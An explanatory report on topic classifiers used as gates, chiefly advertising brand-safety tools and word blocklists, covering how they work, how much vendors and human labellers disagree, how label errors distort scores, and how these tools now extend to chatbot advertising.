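# Topic classifiers as safety boundaries: how they work, how they fail, and what may depend on them

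## What a topic gate is and where it is used

A topic classifier is a program that assigns a text, a web page or a conversation to subject categories such as mental health, politics or weapons. Companies usually use the category to trigger an action, such as leaving an advert off a web page, showing the number of a crisis line in a chatbot, sending a request to a different model or leaving it unanswered. A gate is a classifier together with the rule that turns its output into an action. Context-gated behaviour is anything a system does, or refrains from doing, only when a gate indicates a certain context. Advertisers have run gates at scale for years for "brand safety", the practice of keeping adverts away from content that could harm the advertiser, and their record is the main outside evidence on how reliable gates are.

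Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a week of cheap dinners and adds that she is cooking for one since her husband died in March. The chatbot replies with a meal plan, and a supermarket would pay to advertise beneath it. OpenAI, which shows adverts in ChatGPT, lists grief in its *Ad policies* (2026) among the contexts where adverts do not belong, but adds that a passing reference alone need not exclude them. The policy does not settle whether an advert may appear in this case, so software has to settle it just before the advert would be shown.

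### The parts of a gate

A gate works only on the text that reaches it. If the system passes along just the latest message, and that message asks to swap the lentils for chicken, the gate does not receive the earlier mention of the bereavement. Tools that classify web pages also miss some content. *Mesure de la Brand Safety et de la Brand Suitability* (2024) reports the main vendors' answers to a questionnaire from CESP, the French advertising-measurement body. DoubleVerify said its tools cannot read content behind a login or reader comments that appear only after a click. Moat could not read pages that a script assembles in the browser. When a browser hid the exact page address from outside companies, as browsers increasingly do, Moat used the average past rating of the whole site instead. CESP did not verify the vendors' answers, but companies have little reason to invent limitations.

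Somebody must then define the categories, deciding what counts as sensitive and whether a widow's meal plan falls under death, mental health, personal hardship or none of them. Topic alone is often too coarse a test. *Understanding Brand Safety & Brand Suitability in a Contemporary Media Landscape* (2020), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, compares an article ranking drinks by how fast they make people drunk with one pairing wines with Thanksgiving turkey. Both are about alcohol, but an advertiser may want only the second. The advertising industry therefore separates a "floor" of content that no advert should ever accompany from "suitability", which each brand defines for itself.

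The detector then compares the text with the definitions and produces a score. Grapeshot, the technology behind Moat's ratings, weighted every word on a page, compared the weighted words with sets of words representing topics, and returned a number for the degree of match. A page could match several topics at once. Our dinner conversation might score 0.9 for cooking and 0.4 for grief (invented figures). The customer may see a much coarser rating than this score. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Oracle, Moat's owner, rated each article "safe" or "unsafe", while Integral Ad Science graded some categories from very low risk to high.

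The threshold is the score above which the gate flags a case. With the same detector, the supermarket's advert disappears at a grief threshold of 0.3 but runs at 0.5. Often the people who choose the threshold did not build the detector, and many of the detector's users never choose a threshold. YouTube offers advertisers three tiers of videos, "expanded", "standard" and "limited", which work much like three thresholds. Griffin (2023), in *From brand safety to suitability*, notes that platforms mostly place advertisers in the middle tier by default, and expects most of them to stay there.

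The gate can then withhold the advert, or only record that it ran somewhere doubtful. The Bureau's guide recommends recording as a trial before an advertiser blocks any word outright. The harm a mistake does depends on the action. Wrongly withholding an advert costs somebody a small sum, whereas failing to show a crisis message may do much more harm, even if the two gates use the same detector and threshold.

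The last step is correction. DoubleVerify told CESP that it reclassifies some home pages close to 100 times a day, and that clients can list sites and pages where their own judgement overrides the label. Grapeshot's crawler returned to a page sooner if the text had changed since the last visit and later if it had not, waiting between one hour and 30 days. A page that changed after months without changes could therefore keep its old label for weeks. Correcting a label also protects only later users, so it does not help the widow who has already seen the advert.

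### Two kinds of error

Here are 1,000 invented conversations, of which 50 are truly sensitive.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly sensitive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "flagged as sensitive." The 60 harmless conversations that the gate flagged are false positives, and the 10 sensitive ones that it let through are false negatives, or misses. Recall is the share of truly sensitive conversations that the gate flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly sensitive, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are truly sensitive, here 5%.

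Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure of this gate. The gate decides 930 cases correctly, which is 93%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95% while missing every case it should flag.

The Bureau's guide gives a realistic example of each error. In its example of a false positive, a brand that forbids the word "shooting" blocks an article about a meteor shower because the page's address contains "shooting-stars". The same brand may also forbid "death" and "drunk driving" and still appear beside a report of a woman killed in a crash with a suspected drunk driver. This is a false negative, and it happens because neither term is in the page's address.

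Published error rates are easy to misread because they can use different denominators. The guide puts the "false positive rate" of tools that match words in page addresses at around 20%, without naming a study. The figure makes sense only as a share of flagged cases, which would mean a precision of about 80%. It cannot be a share of all harmless pages, because in the guide's own example the tool flags only 1% of a large brand's adverts. Most statisticians would use "false positive rate" for the share of harmless cases that get flagged, which in the table above is 60 of 950, or about 6%.

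### How advertisers came to build gates

Brands used to advertise online as they did in print, by picking a publication and buying space in it. Programmatic advertising replaced much of that with automatic auctions. Software bids to show an advert to a particular person on whatever page they open, so the brand no longer knows where its adverts run.

On 9 February 2017 The Times (2017) reported that adverts were appearing on extremist YouTube videos. An advert for the Mercedes E-Class appeared on "Beautiful Nasheed", a video that showed the Isis flag and featured a song in praise of jihad. Adverts for the hospice charity Marie Curie ran on videos promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. Mercedes already had a blacklist of terms meant to keep its adverts off unsuitable pages, and it asked its agencies to review the list. It is hard to see which term would have helped with the first video,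 because a nasheed is a devotional song and most videos with the word in the title are harmless.

In March 2017, the Guardian pulled its advertising, and the British government halted its YouTube adverts and called in Google's executives, according to Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017). Within a week, AT&T, Pepsi and Starbucks had followed. More than 250 advertisers joined the boycott, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. Hill (2019) records in *Empire and the megamachine* that some, including Procter & Gamble, stayed away from social media platforms for months or longer.

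Google apologised, and its chief business officer promised stricter default settings, simpler ways to exclude sites and channels, more reviewers, and machine learning to help them (Schindler, 2017, *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*). More than 400 hours of video were reaching YouTube every minute, so people alone could not review it all. Griffin reports that since the boycott, YouTube has automatically assessed every video eligible to earn advertising money.

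The specialist vendors DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Moat were already measuring adverts on YouTube when the boycott began. Oracle bought Moat in 2017 for a reported $850 million and Grapeshot a year later for around $400 million, according to VideoWeek (2024). Oracle advertised its analysis of each page's actual content as an advance on matching keywords in the address. It gave up on advertising in 2024, and AdExchanger's *Inside The Fall Of Oracle's Advertising Business* lists Moat and Grapeshot among the parts that went with it. The other two vendors remain. DoubleVerify took in $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 and is waiting to complete its sale to the audience-measurement company Nielsen, as Rijo (2026) reports in *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes*.

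### When the check runs

The vendor fetches the article, classifies it and stores the rating before the reader opens the page. When the reader arrives and the auction starts, the advertiser's bidding software looks up the rating and does not bid if the page fails the advertiser's requirements. The industry calls this a pre-bid check. Google's buying platform looks up the rating by the page's address, according to *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*. The check depends on the auction passing on a correct and complete address, which does not always happen.

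The check can also run as the page loads. In the setup Smith and colleagues studied, code on the publisher's page sends a request to the vendor, which returns a stored rating or classifies the article on the spot. The publisher's advertising software then takes the result into account. The check can run even later, after the advertiser has bought the space. If the page fails, the tool shows a neutral default advert instead, and the advertiser usually still pays for the slot.

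When a rating is requested also determines who can audit the gate. Pre-bid ratings pass between servers, where outsiders cannot see them, but ratings requested while a page loads are visible in the reader's browser, which is how Smith and colleagues collected them for 3,219 news articles.

This machinery is poorly suited to chatbot conversations. A conversation has no public address, nobody has classified it in advance, and its subject can change with the next message, so a gate has to work on live text and may have to run again at every turn. Established vendors have begun to cover chatbots anyway. In October 2026 Integral Ad Science began reporting on the surroundings of ChatGPT adverts for a small group of advertisers. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, notes that the company did not explain whether it gets data from OpenAI, runs its own code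 or works from samples. Word lists are also in use: OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* offers qualifying advertisers "Negative Phrases" for their own narrow placement requirements.

### Topic, situation and intent

Chatbots now gate adverts and several other behaviours in this way. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that OpenAI pledged in January 2026 to keep adverts away from users under 18 and from sensitive topics such as health and politics. Signs of suicidal thinking in a conversation can bring up a helpline or a more careful style of reply. A request that looks like a step towards a dangerous pathogen or working malware can be refused or handed to another model. Restrictions for minors switch on when a user gives an age under 18 or when software estimates one.

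These gates look alike from the outside, but some have to detect a topic, others a situation or an intent. A topic is what a text is about, such as suicide. A situation is a real person's circumstances, such as a user being in danger tonight. An intent is what somebody means to do, such as use the answer to hurt another person.

Any of these can occur without the others. A sociology student who asks for suicide rates by region raises the topic but is in no danger. Someone who asks how to rehome a dog, end a lease early and write a letter for a daughter to open at eighteen may be in grave danger without mentioning suicide. A toxicologist and a poisoner can ask about the same compound in the same words. In the dinner conversation, the topic is cooking, the situation is bereavement, and there is no harmful intent.

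Written policies tend to mix the three. OpenAI's list of places where adverts should not appear includes "discussions about weapons", which is a topic; a real person's grief or loneliness, which is a situation; and "requests to commit fraud", which comes close to an intent. These entries require different kinds of evidence. Two careful readers who have the full text can usually settle what it is about. Whether the writer is in danger is a fact about the writer's life, and the text is only a clue to it. Intent is even harder to judge, because people with bad intentions have reason to hide them.

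This also affects how recall is measured, because computing it requires knowing which cases belong in the "truly sensitive" row of the table. For topics, people can decide this by reading each case. For situations, they would have to find out what happened to the user. For intents, they may never know, so a recall figure for an intent classifier often measures agreement with the labellers' guesses. This is mostly not a problem for brand safety, since a car advert beside an Isis flag is embarrassing because of what is on the screen, whoever made the video and whoever is watching. The advertisers' record is therefore good evidence about detecting topics, but much weaker evidence about whether a gate can recognise a person in danger.

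## How sensitive categories are defined and how far classifiers agree

A careful reader can tell what an article is about, but needs a rule to decide whether that topic is sensitive. Someone has to write the rule and apply it to each case. A classifier's error rate measures how often it disagrees with those human decisions, so the rate means little to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

In 2024 Google told advertisers that YouTube was "99% brand safe", with an error rate under 1%. "Safe" meant free of content that fell below the minimum standard in one industry document. Under a stricter standard, the same software would have had a higher error rate on the same videos.

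Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, tested how much written rules help one model judge which adverts break an in-house policy, changing one section of the policy at a time. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Without the section on financial claims, the model scored 0.500. A one-sentence description raised that to 0.553, and the full text, written by experts, raised it to 0.833. The section on misleading adverts made much less difference (0.714 without it, 0.740 with it). The financial rules relied on the organisation's own compliance language and disclaimers, which a model could hardly guess.

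### The industry's shared framework

The floor that Google used came from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) founded as a group of advertisers, agencies, platforms and technology companies. GARM published its *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* in September 2020 with eleven categories: adult content, arms, crime, death and military conflict, online piracy, hate speech, obscenity, drugs and alcohol, spam, terrorism, and debated social issues. A later version added misinformation.

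For each category, GARM specified what falls below the floor and up to three levels of risk above it. The level depends mostly on how the content treats its subject. Promoting illegal drug use falls below the floor. Glamorising it is high risk, a drama or breaking news report about it is medium risk, and an educational piece or news feature is low risk. A breaking news report on a drug seizure and a later feature on the same seizure therefore belong at different levels, but a program that only detects the topic could not separate them.

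The framework leaves a lot to judgement, using words such as "insensitive", "irresponsible", "gratuitous" and "excessive" without defining them. "Murder" is on the floor for the death category, but breaking news about death is only medium risk, so readers have to infer that GARM did not mean the floor to cover news reports of murders. The high-risk entry for spam describes the glamorisation of online piracy, apparently because someone copied the text from another row.

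Adoption was voluntary. According to WFA's *Inventory Tier Mapping Documents* (2023), several platforms and vendors had introduced settings that "approximate" the framework, and GARM created a form they could use to disclose what each of their tiers contained.

In August 2024 the social media platform X sued GARM over an alleged advertising boycott. Two days later GARM announced that it would stop work because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024). A US judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that X had not shown harm under antitrust law (Claims Journal, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, 2026). The two sides settled in July, and WFA (2026) ruled out restarting GARM or anything similar.

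Any successor would also face a legal obstacle in the United States. In April 2026 the FTC, the federal competition regulator, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding through GARM and another trade group to impose common brand-safety standards. The agencies settled, and a court has since approved orders barring them from such agreements. Omnicom and IPG are under a similar order, and Havas, the last of the six big agencies, accepted one in July. GARM's categories are still in use. The publisher DPG Media sorts its articles into 12 categories at low or medium risk, and its *Brand Suitability Controls* explains that GARM's high-risk level does not apply to its "premium content".

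### Three vendors rate the news

Smith and colleagues compared the ratings that DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Oracle gave to news articles. They visited 250 popular news sites and kept those whose pages exposed the ratings to a visitor's browser. An anonymous publisher added four more. After they dropped sites that were not in English or always redirected to a subscription page, 51 domains remained. They collected advertising data from 4,352 articles on these domains, and 3,219 of the articles had a rating from at least one vendor.

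At least one vendor flagged 1,416 of the 3,219 articles, or 43.99%. The share was 52.14% on general and breaking news sites and 32.67% on sites that cover one subject, such as finance. Of the articles, 2,547 had a rating from only one vendor, and more ratings could only have raised these figures.

Integral Ad Science flagged 54% of the articles it rated, DoubleVerify 36% and Oracle 22%. These shares do not show how far the vendors agree, because they mostly rated different articles on different sites. The study therefore measured agreement on the 672 articles that more than one vendor rated. Vendors disagreed on 22.98% of the 583 articles that only two of them rated, and were not unanimous on 41.57% of the 89 that all three rated.

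That second figure exaggerates how much the vendors disagree. When three safe-or-unsafe ratings are not unanimous, one vendor differs from the other two, so only two of the three pairs disagree. The average pair therefore disagreed on about 28% of the 89 articles, not far above the 22.98%.

Percentages of agreement are also flattering when most articles are harmless. Two programs that each flag 5% of articles at random would agree on about 90% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the article. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

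alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For two vendors, observed disagreement is the share of articles on which their ratings differ. Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would differ, which is about 2p(1 − p) if a share p of all the ratings is "unsafe". Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance, so the two random programs would score about 0. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.23% of the articles they both rated, and their expected disagreement was about 46%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.372/0.46, or 0.19.

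| Vendors | Articles | Disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and Integral Ad Science | 329 | 29.79% | 0.42 |
| Oracle and DoubleVerify | 249 | 14.06% | 0.53 |
| Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify | 94 | 37.23% | 0.19 |
| All three | 89 | 41.57% | 0.35 |

The 94 articles in the third row include the 89 in the last. The alpha of 0.42 probably also covers those 89, because a disagreement rate of 29.79% cannot produce an alpha above about 0.41.

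Smith and colleagues use Krippendorff's benchmarks for alpha, which are 0.8 for reliable ratings and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Every value in the table is below 0.67. The benchmarks come from content analysis, where researchers normally train coders on one set of instructions, whereas each of these vendors had its own. The low values show that an advertiser cannot swap one vendor's ratings for another's, but each vendor may still have applied its own rules well.

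### Could the vendors all be right?

The vendors disagree partly because they set out to detect different things. Integral Ad Science has 29 categories, DoubleVerify 17 and Oracle 10. Only Integral Ad Science has a politics category, which accounts for flags on 186 articles. An article about a tax vote could therefore be rated unsafe by one vendor and safe by another without either making a mistake.

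Integral Ad Science also does not usually give an overall verdict. Smith and colleagues constructed one by counting an article as unsafe if it triggered any of the 29 categories, which suits only an advertiser that wants to avoid them all. The low alpha of 0.19 and the 89 articles with three ratings come entirely from forbes.com, the only site where Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify both appeared.

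The advertising industry's more general response to such findings is that no single rating is right. In *Explaining brand suitability*, Rijo (2026) attributes this to advertisers' differing tolerance for sensitive content. A brewer and a toymaker should get different results, and the tools are designed to allow this. In Google's buying platform, an advertiser can create a custom DoubleVerify profile or block pages by risk tier.

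But even if the brewer and the toymaker disagree about whether to appear beside a story about terrorism, both need the vendor to recognise that it is about terrorism. Smith and colleagues therefore also compared the vendors category by category. They matched only categories with clearly similar meanings, leaving out pairs such as "Drugs" and "Drug Abuse", and counted two flags as agreement even if one vendor rated the risk low and the other high.

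The vendors still gave inconsistent answers in 231 of 369 comparisons, or 62.60%. This percentage is not comparable with the 22.98% above because it excludes articles that no vendor flagged for the category. Alpha includes those articles, so it better shows whether matching the categories helped. Average alpha rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for Oracle and DoubleVerify and from 0.19 to 0.44 for Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify, but fell from 0.42 to 0.37 for Oracle and Integral Ad Science. Different category lists seem to explain part of the disagreement with DoubleVerify, but they do not explain why Oracle and Integral Ad Science disagreed.

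If one vendor is simply stricter than another, it should flag nearly everything the other flags, and more. DoubleVerify's disagreements with the other two vendors mostly fit this pattern. Oracle alone raised the flag in 41 of its 51 disagreements with DoubleVerify, and Integral Ad Science alone did so in 26 of 32. Disagreements between Oracle and Integral Ad Science were more evenly split, with 75 flags from Oracle alone and 66 from Integral Ad Science alone.

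Even this could hide differences in strictness, because a vendor can be strict on one subject and lenient on another. Hate speech had one of the worst results. Oracle and Integral Ad Science disagreed on 27 of the 31 articles that either had flagged, but Oracle flagged hate speech in only nine articles in the entire sample. Integral Ad Science alone must therefore have flagged at least 22 of the 27, which looks more like a much broader definition of hate speech than like random error.

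Other ratings are harder to justify. Integral Ad Science rated an article about an update to Samsung Galaxy phones as high risk for drugs. Smith and colleagues read the article and found no reason for the rating, and the vendor had rated the same article safe in its separate category for illegal and recreational drugs. DoubleVerify did not apply its death and injury flag to an article reporting that exploding Hezbollah pagers had killed nine people and injured 2,750. Oracle flagged a New Yorker article about Black identity for crime.

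Integral Ad Science's "Adult" and "Sexual Content" ratings also often conflicted. Of 179 articles flagged in at least one of the two categories, 155 were rated safe in the other. The company rated an article about building a highway in Arizona medium risk for adult content, and it rated some articles about rape and sex trafficking safe in one of the categories. It may intend the two names to mean different things, but that would not explain these ratings.

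These examples show that each vendor makes mistakes, but not how many. The study had no set of correct answers, so it could measure only disagreement. If each article has one correct rating, disagreement sets a lower limit on error, because one vendor must be wrong whenever two give opposite ratings. Integral Ad Science and DoubleVerify disagreed on 37.23% of the articles they both rated, so at least one of the two vendors must have been wrong on at least half that share, or about 18.6% of the articles. The study does not show which vendor that was, or how often both were wrong together.

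The pagers exploded in mid-September 2024, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that Oracle was due to shut down its classification service on the 30th. At least some of the study's ratings therefore date from the weeks just after GARM closed. They are now more than two years old, and the two surviving vendors may have improved since.

Vendors still disagreed after the industry had used a common framework for four years, though Smith and colleagues suggest that the lack of a common standard contributes to the inconsistency. They propose a standard with concrete examples, outside audits, a way to appeal and a public set of articles labelled by people, which might work better. They expect advertisers and publishers to get it adopted by demanding it collectively, but the FTC's orders now forbid the largest agencies from doing something similar.

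### How far people agree

Human labels would supply the missing correct answers only if the labellers agreed. They often do when the policy is clear and the material is easy. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged whether chatbot responses were safe under one written policy. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure much like alpha, was 0.786. Kappa was 1.0 on two of the nine sets of responses but 0.475 on the hardest, where all three annotators agreed on only 64% of items.

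*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons annotators disagree: they may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may have different values. The researchers looked for all three in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations and safety experts supplied a reference answer.

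Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were told to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions could fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts considered this safe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough. OpenAI's exemption for a "passing reference" to grief leaves the same kind of gap, since two people could both follow it faithfully and still disagree about the widow's request for a meal plan.

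Differences in values are harder to remove. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot chatted kindly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would give the conversation a single label without showing that either group was mistaken.

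Adding raters does not necessarily help. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, raters read an item and the relevant rule, then judged whether the item broke the rule. Individual answers matched the benchmark's labels, which a language model had generated, 81.6% of the time. If the mismatches had been independent errors, a majority vote of ten raters would have matched the labels about 98% of the time. The reported majority vote, which covered only chatbot responses, matched them 82.7% of the time. Most of the mismatches must therefore have been on items where the raters largely agreed with one another but not with the label.

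Labels are harder to agree on when a prompt hides its intent. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for testing safety classifiers. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. They changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of prompts designed to disguise a harmful purpose, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts.

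### What wrong labels do to a score

If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will score only 90%, because the test counts each wrong label against it. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the classifier's own mistakes are unrelated to them, a classifier with true accuracy a will score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 10% of the labels wrong, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 86%. A classifier trained on labels with the same errors can learn to repeat them, and may then score higher than the perfect classifier despite being less accurate.

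The distortion is larger when sensitive cases are rare. Take the 1,000 invented conversations from earlier, of which 50 are sensitive and 950 harmless. Suppose the labellers recognise all 50 but also mark 2% of the harmless ones, or 19 conversations, as sensitive. The test now has 69 cases labelled sensitive. A perfect gate flags only the original 50 and appears to miss the other 19, so its measured recall is 72%, even though the labellers were right about 98% of the conversations.

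Wrong benchmark labels may have lowered the score of HaloGuard, a safety classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its developers re-examined 1,420 of its apparent failures on an English-language benchmark and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses, but only 3% of the apparent false positives, were due to wrong labels. For example, the benchmark had marked obvious exaggeration and harmless jokes as harmful. The developers had an interest in this result, and they re-examined only the failures. Some of the classifier's apparent successes may also rest on wrong labels, so this kind of review can only raise the score.

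Labels can also depend on the kind of program they are meant to test. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the safety of conversations with AI companions. One person assigned the final category to each of its 2,123 conversations after revisiting the initial labels, using six models' predictions as a reference. The same six models had already screened the conversations, and human reviewers saw only those that at least four models judged unsafe. The benchmark therefore cannot reveal a danger that most of the models overlook.

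## How advertising tools classify pages, and their measured errors

Disputed labels limit how precise an error rate can be, but some errors in advertising are beyond dispute. In July 2019, a list of forbidden words flagged a Financial Times report on Vodafone's deal with Liberty Global because it said the sale had left Liberty Global with a "war chest". Word lists are the crudest tool advertisers use to sort pages, and most published error rates are for these lists.

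### How a word list works

An advertiser or its agency gives the vendor a list of terms. The vendor's software looks for them in each page's address, and sometimes in its text, and a single match blocks the advert. Lists contain 2,000 to 4,000 terms, according to CHEQ's *Brand Safety's Technological Challenge* (2019). CHEQ, which sells advertisers a rival method, obtained one of these lists for a test. The list included "abortions", "al qaeda" and "allegations", and the names of several serial killers and a Nazi general.

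False positives arise because most words have harmless uses, as when Woodstock's financial backer declared the festival "dead" or a basketball player talked about his three-point "shot". Software that also finds terms inside longer words produces more false positives. In CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019), the publisher Hearst complains that articles about Meghan Markle regularly fail the check because her title, Duchess of Sussex, contains "sex".

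Misses arise because a writer can describe a killing without using any listed word, and a photograph has no words at all. The advertiser can add more terms, but each one brings harmless uses of its own. Suppose that each of n terms turns up innocently in a share q of harmless articles, independently of the others. The list then flags this share of harmless articles:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If terms occurred independently, a blocklist of 2,000 terms would block 57% of harmless articles even if each term appeared in only about one in 2,400 of them. Real terms are not independent, and a few common ones such as "dead", "injury" and "gun" account for much of the blocking. But an advertiser that wants to avoid violence will be reluctant to remove those words from its blocklist.

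Lists also go out of date. The general manager of Reuters Digital recalls in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* that some brands blocked the word "Paris" after the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, and that many of them later blocked Reuters' coverage of the 2024 Olympics. In July 2019 one vendor still had 562 clients whose lists included terms left over from past attacks, such as "Las Vegas", "London Bridge" and "Ariana Grande".

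A new event can change blocking rates within weeks. Integral Ad Science blocked 3% of one brand's adverts on The New York Times in January 2020, 6% in February and 36% in March, partly because of terms related to Covid-19. The figures come from BuzzFeed, as cited in Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers*.

### How much harmless content the lists block

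On 18 July 2019, CHEQ ran its 2,000-word list over 225 articles, the first 15 neutral or positive ones on each of 15 news sites. The list flagged 57% of them, with the share ranging from 27% on one site to 73% on two others.

Integral Ad Science and Reuters released a similar test around the start of 2026. They took Reuters pages that Integral Ad Science's context-reading tool had cleared and counted how many a typical word list would have flagged. The list would have flagged 54% of these pages in the news section and 4.27% in the lifestyle section. One lifestyle article, about filming *The Devil Wears Prada 2*, was flagged because its web address contained the word "shot". AdExchanger does not give the number of pages, and the test involved no live campaigns.

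The lifestyle pages that failed had carried 13.5% of that section's impressions (an impression is one showing of one advert). That is about three times the section's average per page, so the share of pages that a list blocks can be much smaller than the share of adverts it blocks. In July 2026, Engage's *Oltre le keyword* reported another Integral Ad Science test, which counted impressions and found that lists blocked 70% of the safe ones.

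In *Immoral & Irrational*, a February 2021 presentation by the publisher Vice, Simone reports that a large technology company's word list blocked thousands of pages on Vice's sites, and that Oracle's context-reading tool rated 93% of those pages safe. If Oracle's ratings were right, the list had a precision of 7%. The 93% is the share of flagged pages that are harmless, so it can't be compared directly with CHEQ's 57%, which is the share of harmless articles that a list flags.

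All these companies had something to sell. CHEQ and Integral Ad Science offer tools that would replace word lists, and in MediaPost's *Brand Safety Overkill Curbs Content Monetization* CHEQ's founder urges marketers to "take a stand" against the lists. Oracle sold the tool that cleared Vice's pages, and Vice was promoting a brand-safety product it had built with Oracle. The Reuters and Vice tests also used the rival product's ratings as the standard for which pages were safe. If that product wrongly passed an unsafe page that the list had blocked, the test counted the list's correct block as an error.

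Findings from Adalytics cast doubt on the 93%. It collected thousands of stored ratings from tools owned by Oracle and Comscore, another vendor, and found that 52.8% of vice.com articles were labeled "unsafe". A tool that labels half of a site unsafe should not clear 93% of the pages that a word list flags. The two figures may come from different tools or settings, but then the 93% depends heavily on which tool Vice chose.

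Other figures are lower. The chief analytics officer of Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, told CHEQ's researchers that a standard list blocks advertising on up to 20% of its content. Integral Ad Science told AdExchanger that word lists alone block only 0.25% of the impressions on its platform, but Reuters' general manager said that advertisers seem to use long lists "in the majority of cases". Both could be right, because Integral's figure covers every kind of site, not just news, and seems to leave out adverts that another of its tools would have blocked anyway. It may also omit auctions in which the advertiser's software never bid.

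CHEQ commissioned an estimate of the cost with the University of Baltimore's business school. It puts American publishers' losses in 2019 at $2.8 billion, and those of British, Japanese and Australian publishers at another $400 million. The researchers assumed that 40% of premium news inventory is harmless, that lists wrongly block 57% of this, and that lists apply to 80% of adverts. Multiplying these gives 18% of revenue, or about $2.2 billion of the $12 billion that American news sites earned from advertising. The published figure is 23%, roughly the result if the 80% is left out. Leaving it out also gives the published loss for Japan, $98 million, to the nearest million.

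Publishers may also recover some of the money that the estimate counts as lost, because another advertiser with a different list may buy the space, or the first advertiser may spend its budget on another page of the same site. The researchers also assume that 60% of premium news inventory is truly unsuitable for cautious brands. A perfect filter would therefore withhold those brands' adverts from more pages than the faulty lists wrongly block, so much of what publishers lose is due to how advertisers define "safe".

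### Errors that fall on particular groups

CHEQ's best-known figure is that the list flagged 73% of neutral or positive LGBTQ stories. This comes from 30 articles on two sites, The Advocate and PinkNews, so the list must have flagged 22 of them. Even if CHEQ had chosen the articles at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The two sites also seem to have the two highest rates among CHEQ's 15 sites. If so, the list flagged about 55% of the articles on the other 13, a difference that is suggestive but not conclusive.

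The cause of these errors is easier to establish than their size. The list did not flag every mention of "gay", but nearly all lists contain terms such as "lesbian", "bisexual" or "same sex marriage", which appear in ordinary reporting about gay and bisexual people. One flagged story reported that the American and Dutch women's football teams had five lesbian and bisexual players. CHEQ found an even higher rate, 75%, for articles about history, but those were flagged for words about wars and killings, which are at least related to what the advertiser wanted to avoid.

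Vice's examples of blocked words include "BLM", "cisgender", "intersex" and "obese". In June 2020 Vice found that its coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests earned advertising at a rate 57% lower than its other news, and blamed advertisers' blocking. Bishop (2021) found that word lists penalised LGBTQ influencers, whom brands pay to promote products. Brands may not know which words they block. The editor of PinkNews told CHEQ that brands were often "really surprised" when he sent them their own lists.

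It is less clear whether context-reading tools treat groups equally. In May 2024 Integral Ad Science rated the home page of The Root, a magazine for Black readers, medium risk for violence. In ten of the twelve months to March 2024, the home page of The Washington Post received the same rating at least once, so The Root's rating alone does not establish bias. To settle the question, researchers would need people to read articles about different groups and decide which are harmless, then compare how often a tool flags the harmless articles about each group.

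### Tools that read the whole page

Context-reading tools weigh many words together, so "shot" counts for less on a page full of cameras and costumes. At Oracle, a team of linguists built and updated the categories. Integral Ad Science gives publishers separate ratings, from "very low" to "high", for adult content, alcohol, drugs, hate speech, offensive language, violence and what seems to be illegal downloads.

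Vocabulary can still mislead these tools, and they can only classify the content they receive. Oracle's tool flagged an Economist article on molecular biology for death and injury, probably because it discussed "programmed cell death". Every cartoon in Adalytics' sample from The Economist passed as safe, including one with a Nazi symbol and the words "white power", so the tool evidently did not read images or the text inside them. The same tool labelled 77% of the magazine's obituaries unsafe. They were about death, but few readers would find an advert beside a footballer's obituary offensive.

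Vendors also have to choose which pages to classify. According to DoubleVerify's *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025), the company classifies a page only once it has attracted a certain amount of advertising. Until then the page is "unclassified", and the customer decides whether adverts may run there. DoubleVerify says most users of its pre-bid product block such pages, but other users' adverts can appear on pages it has not classified.

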